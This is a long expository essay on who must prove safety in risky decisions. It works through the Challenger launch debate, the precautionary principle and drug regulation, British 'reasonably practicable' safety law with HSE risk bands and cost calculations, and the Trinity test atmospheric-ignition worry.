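At about 11 p.m. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended a launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke up. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended. But the more senior NASA officials who had to approve the launch, including the launch director, never heard that the engineers had objected. The launch director later said he would have called it off if he had known.

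When Challenger took off, the air temperature was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier shuttle launch. The Rogers Commission estimated that the coldest part of the joint that failed was 28°F, give or take 5 degrees. Hot gas leaked through the joint and damaged the shuttle's fuel tank, and the vehicle broke apart.

### Proving that the seal would fail

Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had needed to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". He called this the reverse of an ordinary flight review, in which a contractor has to show that its equipment is ready. Lund had the same impression. He testified that "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and that he couldn't prove absolutely that the motor wouldn't work. He realized only days later that the roles had switched.

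McDonald testified that after a private discussion, Thiokol's managers said the temperature data were inconclusive and therefore recommended a launch. Normally, inconclusive data about whether a seal would hold would have been a reason to wait.

The engineers had also taken on a nearly impossible task. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved the joints would fail. Six booster joints of this kind flew that morning in roughly similar cold, and five held, so a claim that cold joints always fail would have been false. Boisjoly could honestly have shown only that failure was more likely in the cold, and nobody had told him how likely it had to be to stop the launch.

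Hardy and Mulloy remembered the evening differently. Hardy said that people had asked penetrating questions, as they did at many reviews, and that anyone who wanted to speak could. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said the engineers' data "didn't hold together". NASA's position had some basis, because Thiokol had certified the boosters earlier that month and was now asking for a limit that none of the launch rules contained. From Mulloy's point of view, everyone had already declared the shuttle ready, and it was up to Thiokol to bring evidence that it wasn't.

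That defense is weak because the approval had not covered such cold weather. McDonald argued that night that the motor was supposed to work between 40 and 90°F, and that even those who doubted the 53°F limit had no basis for going below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was well above it. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a huge mass of fuel stays warm for hours even when the air is cold enough to freeze the seals. If NASA had asked for evidence that the joints would seal at about 28°F, nobody could have offered much more than the two tests at 30°F.

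The engineers could also have made more of the data they had. Much of the argument about temperature turned on two flights that had leaked, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, which made temperature look irrelevant. But flights without damage are evidence too. The Los Angeles Times (1986) printed the commission's count:

| Temperature at launch | Launches | Launches with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 61°F or warmer | 21 | 4 |
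| Below 61°F | 3 | 3 |

Seven of the 24 flights had damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest flights would all be among those seven is

7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 ≈ 1.7%

This figure is rough, partly because people who already knew the results drew the line at 61°F. There were also only three cold flights, and all three landed safely, so the figure falls well short of proving that a launch at 28°F would end in disaster. But it casts serious doubt on the claim that the cold did not matter, and someone who had to show that the launch was safe would have had to address it.

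### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman also reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. For a crew of seven, the engineers' estimate implies 0.07 expected deaths per flight, a thousand times as many as the managers' estimate implies.

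The record of other rockets supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle also had two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that for a crewed vehicle, the probability of success must be very close to 1. Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

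*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is

- with a risk of 1 in 100: 1 − (99/100)^25 ≈ 22%
- with a risk of 1 in 100,000: 1 − (99,999/100,000)^25 ≈ 0.025%

So the accident would have been unlucky but not surprising if the engineers were right, and extremely unlikely if the managers were. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

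Engineers disagreed among themselves about the risk. Those at the manufacturer put the chance of a shuttle main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of at least 100, so it would be too simple to conclude that engineers know the risk and managers don't. Whoever has the burden of proof needs to explain where their estimate comes from, and the managers based theirs on little besides a run of successful flights.

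Feynman was especially critical of how officials interpreted the damaged seals. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which the seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. He compared relying on earlier flights to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from having survived the first shot.

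The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained this differently. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she had studied corporate misconduct and expected to find more of it at NASA, but she concluded that the managers had largely followed the rules. Each time an O-ring came back damaged, engineers and managers analyzed the damage, decided it was acceptable, and flew again. They came to treat damage that had once been a warning as normal, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

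Some of the testimony fits her account well. Boisjoly's own chart that night included the reasons Thiokol had kept flying despite the damage, and he said he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions. NASA had stopped recording O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so reports of it no longer reached senior managers. When the engineers objected to the launch, they were partly arguing against a judgment they had helped to make.

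The commission was harder on the managers. In its view, Thiokol's management gave in to Marshall "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy had also waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of O-ring damage, for six flights in a row. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission thought that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

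NASA already placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch. If Vaughan is right, that was not enough. The managers thought they had met the burden because they treated each safe flight with a damaged seal as evidence that the next would be safe. A rule about the burden of proof would also have to define what counts as evidence, including whether people may treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.

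### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Both stories seem to support the strong precautionary principle, which Sunstein rejects because he thinks it forbids every option. Drug regulation is one of his examples. If a new heart medicine might have a lethal side effect, the principle forbids selling it, but it also seems to forbid keeping the medicine off the market, because people might die without it.

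Even if the principle gives no guidance, many people think it does, and Sunstein attributes this to how they think about danger. They dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so the harm from a new drug troubles them more than the cures they never receive. They also tend to assume that nature is benign and that new technologies are not. Dangers that come easily to mind seem more serious, and people who picture a terrible outcome often neglect how improbable it is. As a result, they see the danger on only one side of a decision.

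Sunstein accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation, and that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster. But he wants regulators to consider all the risks of a decision, including those their own regulation creates.

Noah Sachs, a law professor, defends the strong version. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, divides it into two claims:

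1. Regulators should presume that they will restrict a product or activity that seriously threatens health or the environment, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat.
2. The person who wants to sell the product or carry out the activity has the burden of overcoming that presumption.

On this reading, the principle gives a definite answer, which is to restrict the activity until its proponent has met the burden of proof. It does not demand zero risk. Lawmakers could even combine it with cost-benefit analysis by requiring the proponent to prove that the benefits outweigh the costs. Sachs's favorite example of the principle already in use is the FDA's review of new drugs, which puts the burden on the manufacturer. Companies still get new drugs approved.

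Sachs thinks the main practical benefit of making companies prove safety is research. A company that cannot sell a product until it has shown that the product is acceptably safe loses money if it doesn't study the risks. He contrasts drugs with industrial chemicals, which American companies made or imported at a rate of more than 73 billion pounds a day. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the government had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it, so companies had little reason to look for dangers. As a result, Sachs writes, basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys and other products. Congress substantially revised the law in 2016.

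He also argues on moral grounds that people who want to market a possibly dangerous product are obliged to justify the risk. This is close to Steigleder's argument that the burden belongs to whoever has the power to decide.

Sachs's reply works against the charge that the principle forbids everything, because a rule can specify who must provide evidence, and what happens until they do, without contradicting itself. The reply is less successful against Sunstein's other point, that waiting can also kill people. A company that has not finished its research may have a medicine that would save thousands of patients, but under Sachs's rule they must wait until the company can prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

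Sachs concedes that the principle should not govern every risk. He thinks it most attractive where people are very uncertain how serious or how frequent a harm might be, or where the harms and benefits fall on different people. People were that uncertain about both thalidomide in 1960 and the cold O-rings. But they may be just as uncertain about an experimental treatment for a fatal disease, where waiting does much more harm.

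### Blocking a good drug and allowing a bad one

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake about a new drug:

| | The drug is good | The drug is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator allows it** | Patients benefit | Patients die from the drug |
| **The regulator blocks it** | Patients die from their illness | Patients escape the harm |

Let *p* be the probability that the drug is dangerous, *H* the number of deaths if the regulator allows a dangerous drug, and *B* the number of deaths if the regulator blocks a good one. Allowing the drug has an expected harm of *pH* deaths, and blocking it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*B* deaths. The two are equal when

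*p* = *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the drug is more likely than this to be dangerous, blocking it saves lives on average. Suppose a new sedative would kill 10,000 people if it is dangerous, while blocking a good one would lead to only 10 deaths because other sedatives exist. The threshold is 10/10,010, or about 0.1%, so the regulator should keep the sedative off the market unless the company can show that the chance that it is dangerous is lower than that. Now suppose a heart drug would kill 1,000 people if it is dangerous, but blocking a good one would lead to 4,000 deaths. The threshold rises to 80%, so the regulator should allow the drug even if it is more likely than not to be dangerous, as long as the chance is below 80%.

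The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about standards of proof in Addington. Under the formula, Sunstein's objection seems to matter a great deal for the heart drug and very little for the sedative. Some people would set a stricter standard than the formula does, because they think killing patients with a drug is worse than letting them die of their illness, or because they are especially averse to large disasters. British safety law also favors caution, since a company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

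The formula counts only deaths, so it needs some changes before it can be applied to *Challenger*. A shuttle flight saves few lives, if any, and by this measure NASA should never have launched one. People accepted the danger for the sake of science, national prestige and the shuttle's other uses. But the choice that night was between launching in the cold and launching in warmer weather. Early in the evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. A few hours might not have brought the joints to 53°F, and a longer wait would have cost money and disrupted the schedule. But the longer wait would have achieved the same goal at a lower risk to the crew, and no patients would have died because of the delay.

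Some drug delays have probably caused many deaths. In 1985 the policy analyst Dale Gieringer compared the United States with countries that approved drugs sooner. He estimated that each decade American delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths, while stricter regulation prevented perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. If he was roughly right, the FDA's caution caused more deaths than it prevented. But his range is wide, and any such estimate depends on guesses about how many patients would have received a drug, how well it would have worked, and how many disasters a faster regulator would have let through. Since the 1980s the FDA has created faster procedures for approving drugs for serious diseases, so his figures do not describe its present performance.

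People who die waiting for a drug are hard to identify, because the heart attack or cancer that killed them might have done so even if they had received it. Victims of Hansson's third chemical are similarly hard to tell apart from ordinary lung cancer cases. Children injured by thalidomide are easier to identify, so regulators have good reason to expect more blame for allowing a bad drug than for blocking a good one, even if blocking the good one kills more people.

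That also makes thalidomide and *Challenger* a biased sample, because people remember both for how they turned out. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962, but reviewers who delay safe drugs rarely get one. If thalidomide had been harmless, she might now be an example of a bureaucrat who kept a useful medicine from patients over paperwork. Similarly, suppose that the cold gave *Challenger* a 1 in 5 chance of disaster. The shuttle would probably have landed safely, and Boisjoly would have looked like an engineer who had nearly made NASA postpone a launch for no reason, even though a 1 in 5 chance of killing seven people is far too high.

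These two cases suggest that people with the same inconclusive data may reach opposite decisions depending on who has to prove what. They aren't enough to judge how well a burden of proof works in general. For that, researchers would also have to count the safe drugs that regulators delayed and the launches held up by needless warnings, not only the disasters.

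## British safety law: how far a danger must be reduced

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and regulators prefer the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and treat the two as equivalent. Courts and regulators have defined the duty in unusual detail, sometimes down to the number of pounds an employer is expected to spend. This sum rises with the danger, and an employer who refuses to spend it must prove that the refusal was justified.

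### A death in a Welsh mine

In 1947 part of an underground road collapsed at a colliery in south Wales and killed a miner named Edwards. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines. According to *Case Law* (2011), a short summary for students, the stretch that collapsed had no timber supports, although other stretches did. The Board argued that supporting every road would cost far too much in relation to the risk.

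The Board's comparison favoured its own case because it counted the cost of shoring up every road in every mine. Another summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2010), explains that the Board needed to support only the roads that required it.

The Court of Appeal decided the case in 1949, and its test is still in use. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only after showing "a gross disproportion between them", meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

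The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, has built its guidance on these remarks. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts the test with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company takes a precaution only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under the British test, the company must take the precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

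HSE also tells its inspectors to ignore whether a particular company can afford a precaution, because it has to treat companies alike, whatever their size or finances. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. In effect, this requires the company to find out what its options are. But in the rare case where a business could not achieve its essential purpose without a dangerous design, HSE accepts the design and asks only how to make it safer.

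### What the accused must prove

*Edwards* was a claim for compensation, as SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out, but an employer who breaks the 1974 Act commits a crime. Prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Under section 40 of the Act, however, once the prosecutor has proved that the employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The employer only has to show that this is more likely than not, the ordinary civil standard.

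An organisation can be convicted under the Act even if nobody was hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum over bacteria in its cooling towers and held that "risk" in the Act means the possibility of danger.

Section 40 seems to conflict with the presumption of innocence, which the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. A jury might have to convict an employer even if it thought he had quite possibly done everything practicable. In *R v Davies* (2002) an employer argued that the accused should only have to present some evidence that nothing more was practicable, and that the prosecutor should then have to prove that more was. In the terms used earlier, he wanted section 40 to impose a burden of production but not a burden of persuasion.

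The Court of Appeal disagreed, for several reasons:

- The employer had chosen to run a business in a regulated field, usually for profit.
- The prosecutor still had to prove that the employer owed a duty and had failed to keep people safe.
- The employer knew what precautions were available and why nobody had taken them, while a prosecutor might struggle to find out.
- The offense carried a fine but no prison sentence.

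The House of Lords took the same approach to section 40 in *R v Chargot* (2008). But since 2009 most offenses under the Act have carried up to two years in prison, so the last reason no longer applies to them. The other reasons closely resemble Steigleder's argument that whoever has the power to decide should justify the danger. They are much less persuasive when applied to someone who didn't choose the activity or could not have known about the precautions.

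### Three bands of risk

Some dangers are too great for any business to justify, and others are so small that inspectors have better things to do. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, therefore sorts risks into three bands by one person's chance of dying in a year:

| Band | Yearly chance of death | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
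| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | The activity may go on if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE usually demands nothing further |

The limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". It is ten times stricter than the limit for workers, which fits the idea that a danger needs more justification when the people exposed to it have not agreed to it. Even in the lowest band of risk, a company must take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable.

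HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits rarely matter. In 1999–2000, workers in farming, forestry and related trades had about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying in an accident at work, far below the limit. The lower boundary is much smaller than the chance of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime.

Accidents that kill many people at once have a separate limit. HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000. The figure comes from a study of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. After improvements, government ministers judged the risk there to be just tolerable.

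A separate limit is necessary because the three bands can miss a disaster. Suppose 20,000 people live around a chemical plant that has a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of releasing a toxic cloud. The cloud would kill 50 of them, and the wind would decide which 50. Each resident's yearly chance of dying is

50/20,000 × 1/4,000 = 1 in 1,600,000

The plant is broadly acceptable when judged by each resident's own risk, but intolerable under the limit for large accidents. HSE counts large accidents separately because, it says, society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. HSE can therefore object to a danger that is tiny for each person, unlike ex ante contractualists, who count only the strongest individual complaint.

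### How much to spend on preventing an explosion

Between the extremes, a company has to work out whether a precaution costs too much. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will operate for 25 years. Each year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion, so the chance over its lifetime is about 25 in 100,000, or 1 in 4,000. HSE puts a money value on each death or injury, using 2003 prices, and multiplies the total by that chance:

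| Casualties | Number | Value of preventing each | Value × chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | | **£9,283** |

The explosion would cause casualties valued at about £37 million on this scale. But it probably won't happen, so removing the danger is worth only £9,283. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company should spend up to that amount.

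The British test goes further by multiplying the benefit by a disproportion factor, which is the number of times the cost may exceed the benefit before the disproportion counts as gross:

most the company must spend = benefit × disproportion factor

The limit is about £18,600 with a factor of 2 and about £93,000 with a factor of 10. Suppose a new cooling system would remove the danger for £50,000, about 5.4 times the benefit. The company may refuse to install it if the factor is 2, but must install it if the factor is 10. HSE suggests that a factor above 10 is unlikely, and that a company must justify using a factor below 10 for this plant.

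No court has said how large the factor should be. HSE has no formula for it, but it has rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They suggest a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk, and 10 for those at high risk.

Because both the benefit and the factor rise with the danger, the required spending can rise faster than the danger does. Suppose one plant has the benefit in HSE's example and a factor of 2, and another is ten times as likely to explode and has a factor of 10:

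- first plant: £9,283 × 2 ≈ £18,600
- second plant: £92,830 × 10 ≈ £928,000

The second danger is ten times as great, but the company must be willing to spend 50 times as much to remove it. These figures illustrate the second of the five steps, although the exact ratio depends on factors that nobody has fixed.

The answer also depends on the estimated chance of an explosion. HSE warns that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the true chance were three times as high, the limit with a factor of 10 would rise from £93,000 to about £279,000. A company that rejected a £150,000 precaution on the original estimate would not have shown that the cost was grossly disproportionate. HSE therefore expects companies to use cautious figures or to show that their conclusion holds when the figures change.

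HSE's comparison between bruised knees and an explosion leaves out the probability. If an explosion that would kill 150 people had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, preventing those deaths over 25 years would be worth about £50,000. Even if a company had to spend up to 10 times that amount, the limit would be about £500,000, so it could refuse to spend £1 million. Spending £1 million is "obviously" proportionate only if the explosion is more likely than that, or if the size of the disaster counts for more than it does in this calculation.

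HSE does not let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. Nor can a company use one to depart from established good practice, unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. HSE also wants companies to consider removing a hazard before adding protection against it. It says it would not license a reactor of the type used at Chernobyl, because under some conditions a loss of cooling water would speed up the nuclear reaction.

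### Is the test too strict?

Critics think the gross disproportion test makes people spend too much. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a 2011 judgment from Britain's highest court that called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The Act's wording is only "reasonably practicable", and the word "gross" comes from *Edwards*. Nail's law firm has an interest here because it had proposed a replacement test to a government review of nuclear regulation.

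That review, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), largely adopted the firm's proposal. The taskforce wanted companies to do what is proportionate to the risk, without any special bias toward safety. It also complained that nuclear companies and regulators had become far too cautious. One of its examples is the nuclear regulator's target for the radiation that a member of the public receives from a site. The regulator took HSE's 1 in 1,000,000 boundary and divided it by the estimated risk of death from radiation, 5% per sievert (a unit of radiation dose):

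1/1,000,000 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

A passenger on one transatlantic flight receives about four times that dose, and the average person in Britain receives more than 100 times that dose every year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. Inspectors are supposed to use the target to decide when to stop asking for improvements, but the taskforce found that companies and regulators treated it as a goal.

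In another of its cases, an inspector reviewing a Japanese reactor design suggested other ways to lift spent fuel, including a ramp that needed a structure 230 meters long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after a lot of extra time and expense.

These cases are weaker evidence against the *Edwards* test than they look. The taskforce called the proposed reactor changes "grossly disproportionate", so the existing test, properly applied, would already have excused the company from making them. The problem seems to be that companies find it easier to pay for a precaution than to argue with an inspector. A looser test might give them more confidence to argue, but it would also help companies that want to avoid worthwhile precautions.

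The taskforce had a similar complaint about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear companies have to produce one before they build or run a plant. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers called these documents excessively detailed and said their authors should own and understand them, instead of leaving consultants to tick boxes. They also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026, while maintaining the current level of protection.

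### Paying more than a life is worth on paper

HSE values preventing a death at about £1.3 million, so a factor of 10 can require a company to spend about £13 million for each death it expects to prevent. Economists would call £1.3 million the break-even point. Keating (2003), in *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution*, gives a moral argument for spending more than that.

Keating, an American law professor, starts from the fact that accident law works mostly through compensation. Someone who carelessly breaks a neighbor's window has to pay for a new one, which encourages people to take care. But no payment can restore a life, and American courts don't try to charge a careless company for what the life was worth to the victim. They may award damages for the family's losses, but the company pays nothing for the largest part of the harm. The law therefore puts too little financial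 pressure on companies to take care where the harm is worst.

One could try to fix this by charging companies more. Keating thinks that the problem goes deeper, because cost-benefit analysis measures what people prefer in dollars, and fairness also matters when some people's profits or convenience may cost other people their lives. He concentrates on injuries with three features:

1. They are severe and irreparable.
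2. People could avoid them by giving up the activity that causes them.
3. The activity is so large and goes on for so long that some people are certain to suffer them.

Brown lung disease, which people get from breathing cotton dust, has all three. By one estimate, about 100,000 American cotton workers and retirees had the disease, including 35,000 with its most severe form. Keating defends two standards in American safety law that demand more than the break-even point. Under the feasibility standard, a company must remove every significant risk of such injuries unless doing so would cripple the activity. Under the safety standard, it must remove every significant risk, whatever the cost.

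British law falls between weighing costs against benefits and applying the safety standard. The disproportion factor requires companies to spend more on reducing a risk than the reduction is worth, though cost still limits what they must do. The unacceptable band works more like the safety standard.

Economists reply that money spent beyond the break-even point could save more lives elsewhere. If a chemical company spends £13 million to prevent one expected death, and a road scheme could prevent a death for £1.3 million, the same £13 million could prevent about ten deaths on the roads. Keating acknowledges this argument and cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who worried about spending millions on rescuing a few identified people when general safety measures would protect many more. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* similarly recommends consistent values for preventing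 deaths, so that departments spend more where it does the most good.

This argument is strong for a government with a fixed safety budget but weaker for a private company, because a company that saves £13 million on precautions won't usually spend it on safer roads. Similarly, HSE says that when it considers a safety measure for the railways, it can't ask whether the National Health Service could make better use of the money, because only the government can decide that. But a company's owners don't always bear the whole cost of a precaution. If strict rules make nuclear power too expensive, people may burn more gas or coal instead, and some people will die from the pollution.

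The philosopher Annette Baier, whom Keating also cites, raises another problem for the economists. There is almost always a more efficient way to save lives, so a rule of always spending money where it saves the most lives could excuse leaving nearly anyone to die.

Keating's third feature makes his argument harder to apply to a rare catastrophe. Cotton mills are certain to injure somebody, but a plant with a 1 in 4,000 chance of exploding will probably never injure anyone that way. Endörfer's ex post contractualism has the same difficulty. But the point about irreparable harm still applies, and it is stronger when everyone who might have been compensated could die together.

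### Losses without an agreed price

HSE's method requires putting a monetary value on the loss, but HSE says there are no generally agreed weights for a child's death compared with an old person's, for a dreaded cause of death, or for irreversible harm to future generations. In practice it uses rough conventions, such as counting a death from cancer as two deaths in the checklist.

Extending the method to human extinction shows how far it can go. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. With HSE's 2003 price for a death, removing that danger would be worth

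8,000,000,000 × £1,336,800 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ £10.7 billion

With a factor of 10, the developers would have to be willing to spend about £107 billion. So under this method, even a very small chance of extinction would justify enormously expensive precautions, although there is no agreed price for extinction. The figure covers only people already alive, and leaves out anyone who might have been born later and anything else that would be lost.

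It would be a mistake to take the exact sum seriously, because HSE's price comes from decisions about road safety, where a scheme slightly reduces many people's chances of dying. It is not a price for a particular person's life, let alone for everyone's. If extinction is infinitely bad, the formula sets no limit on spending, however small the probability. The limit for large industrial accidents doesn't help either. If it fell in proportion as the number of deaths rose from 50 to eight billion, it would be about 1 in 800 billion per year, and HSE doubts that the original limit is valid even for a burst dam.

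HSE follows a different procedure when nobody can estimate the probability or the consequences with enough confidence. It takes precautions if there is good reason, from evidence or a plausible theory, to believe serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely. Unlike the strong precautionary principle, this requires somebody to give a reason for concern. HSE then considers credible ways the harm could happen, including the worst possible one if the uncertainty is great enough, and bases its controls on them. For example, it may treat a chemical suspected of causing cancer as though it were known to do so. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, although a thorough search that keeps finding nothing does provide some.

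If the benefits can't justify the risk, HSE will consider banning the activity. It also believes society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however improbable, but it does not say how bad a consequence has to be.

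## The Trinity test: a small chance of ending the world

In July 1942 a small group of physicists had to consider a danger to everyone on Earth. Robert Oppenheimer had brought them to Berkeley, California, to work out whether an atomic bomb was possible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale et al., 2023) reports a tradition that they quickly decided it was and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb.

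An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb also uses fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and needs the heat of a fission bomb to start the fusion. Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's keenest supporter, asked what that heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If fusion in one patch of air could set off fusion in the next, a single bomb might burn the whole atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth.

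Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, recalled the episode in a 1991 interview with Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called igniting the atmosphere a terrible possibility and told his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". In *The Los Alamos Primer*, Serber (1992) remembers the question being open for only a few hours. But Compton's worry got into a document sent to Washington, and occasionally someone there noticed it and raised the question again.

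### Why the air doesn't burn

A wet log goes out if it loses heat faster than the flames produce it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller applied the same reasoning to air in a secret report, LA-602. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains their report.

A bomb heats the air around it, and the nitrogen nuclei start to move very fast. They repel each other electrically, but the fastest ones may still collide and fuse. The fragments fly off and heat the nuclei around them, which leads to more fusion. They also heat the electrons in the air, and hot electrons give off X-rays. The air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next patch of air. The authors called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor:

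safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain from fusion

If the safety factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they collide, so the calculation used assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that two nuclei always react if they touch. Even so, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) gives an energy loss 1,000 times the energy gain at 11 billion kelvins, far above the tens of millions that real bombs briefly reach.

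The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, which "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called the "only disquieting feature" of the results. At about 100 billion kelvins, the factor was below 3. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, and the first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The paper also found that in a very large ball of hot air, the electrons would lose energy to light in a second way. According to the paper, this would make a chain reaction impossible even with far bigger bombs.

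Their conclusion was less confident. They wrote that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that a distant possibility remained that the air might burn in some less simple way. Because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations", they considered "further work on the subject highly desirable".

That work took place in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, later said that nobody had told them directly why anyone wanted the data. Nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed.

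### What was on paper before the test

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished their report in August 1946, 13 months after the army carried out the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert. Nobody can have relied on the report in July 1945, though popular accounts often cite it to show that the scientists knew the test was safe.

Much less survives from before the test. Bethe made his calculation in 1942. He recalled that Konopinski later made much better ones at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and wrote "one or two very good papers" on the subject. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, which historians know from references to it. Oppenheimer summarized the Berkeley meeting in a memorandum of August 20, 1942. Chadwick and colleagues describe its passages on hydrogen fusion but mention none about the air.

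So before the test, the physicists had calculations but no measurements of the reaction they were worried about. Teller wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". But he was trying to show that the hydrogen bomb was safe, so he had a motive to make Trinity sound riskier.

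The physicists' other predictions about fusion give some reason for doubt. The Berkeley group concluded that one method of making a hydrogen bomb could be "guaranteed to work", but building one took another decade. That mistake was reassuring about the risk of igniting the air, because fusion was harder to start than they had thought. But when physicists at Los Alamos measured the fusion of deuterium with tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen) in 1945–46, they found it much more likely than they had expected, and about 100 times as likely as the fusion of deuterium with itself.

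Yet the physics, though thinly documented, was strong enough that an error of that size would not have changed the answer for nitrogen. If the true fusion rate had been 100 times the estimate, the loss at 11 billion kelvins would still have been ten times the gain, and no bomb could heat the air to close to that temperature.

Because of secrecy, the people who checked the argument were also building the bomb. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, complained about this kind of reasoning in March 1946, when the navy was preparing to explode a bomb underwater. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he told Bethe that to an outsider, the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked "exceedingly weak". He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it later learned how flimsy the evidence had been.

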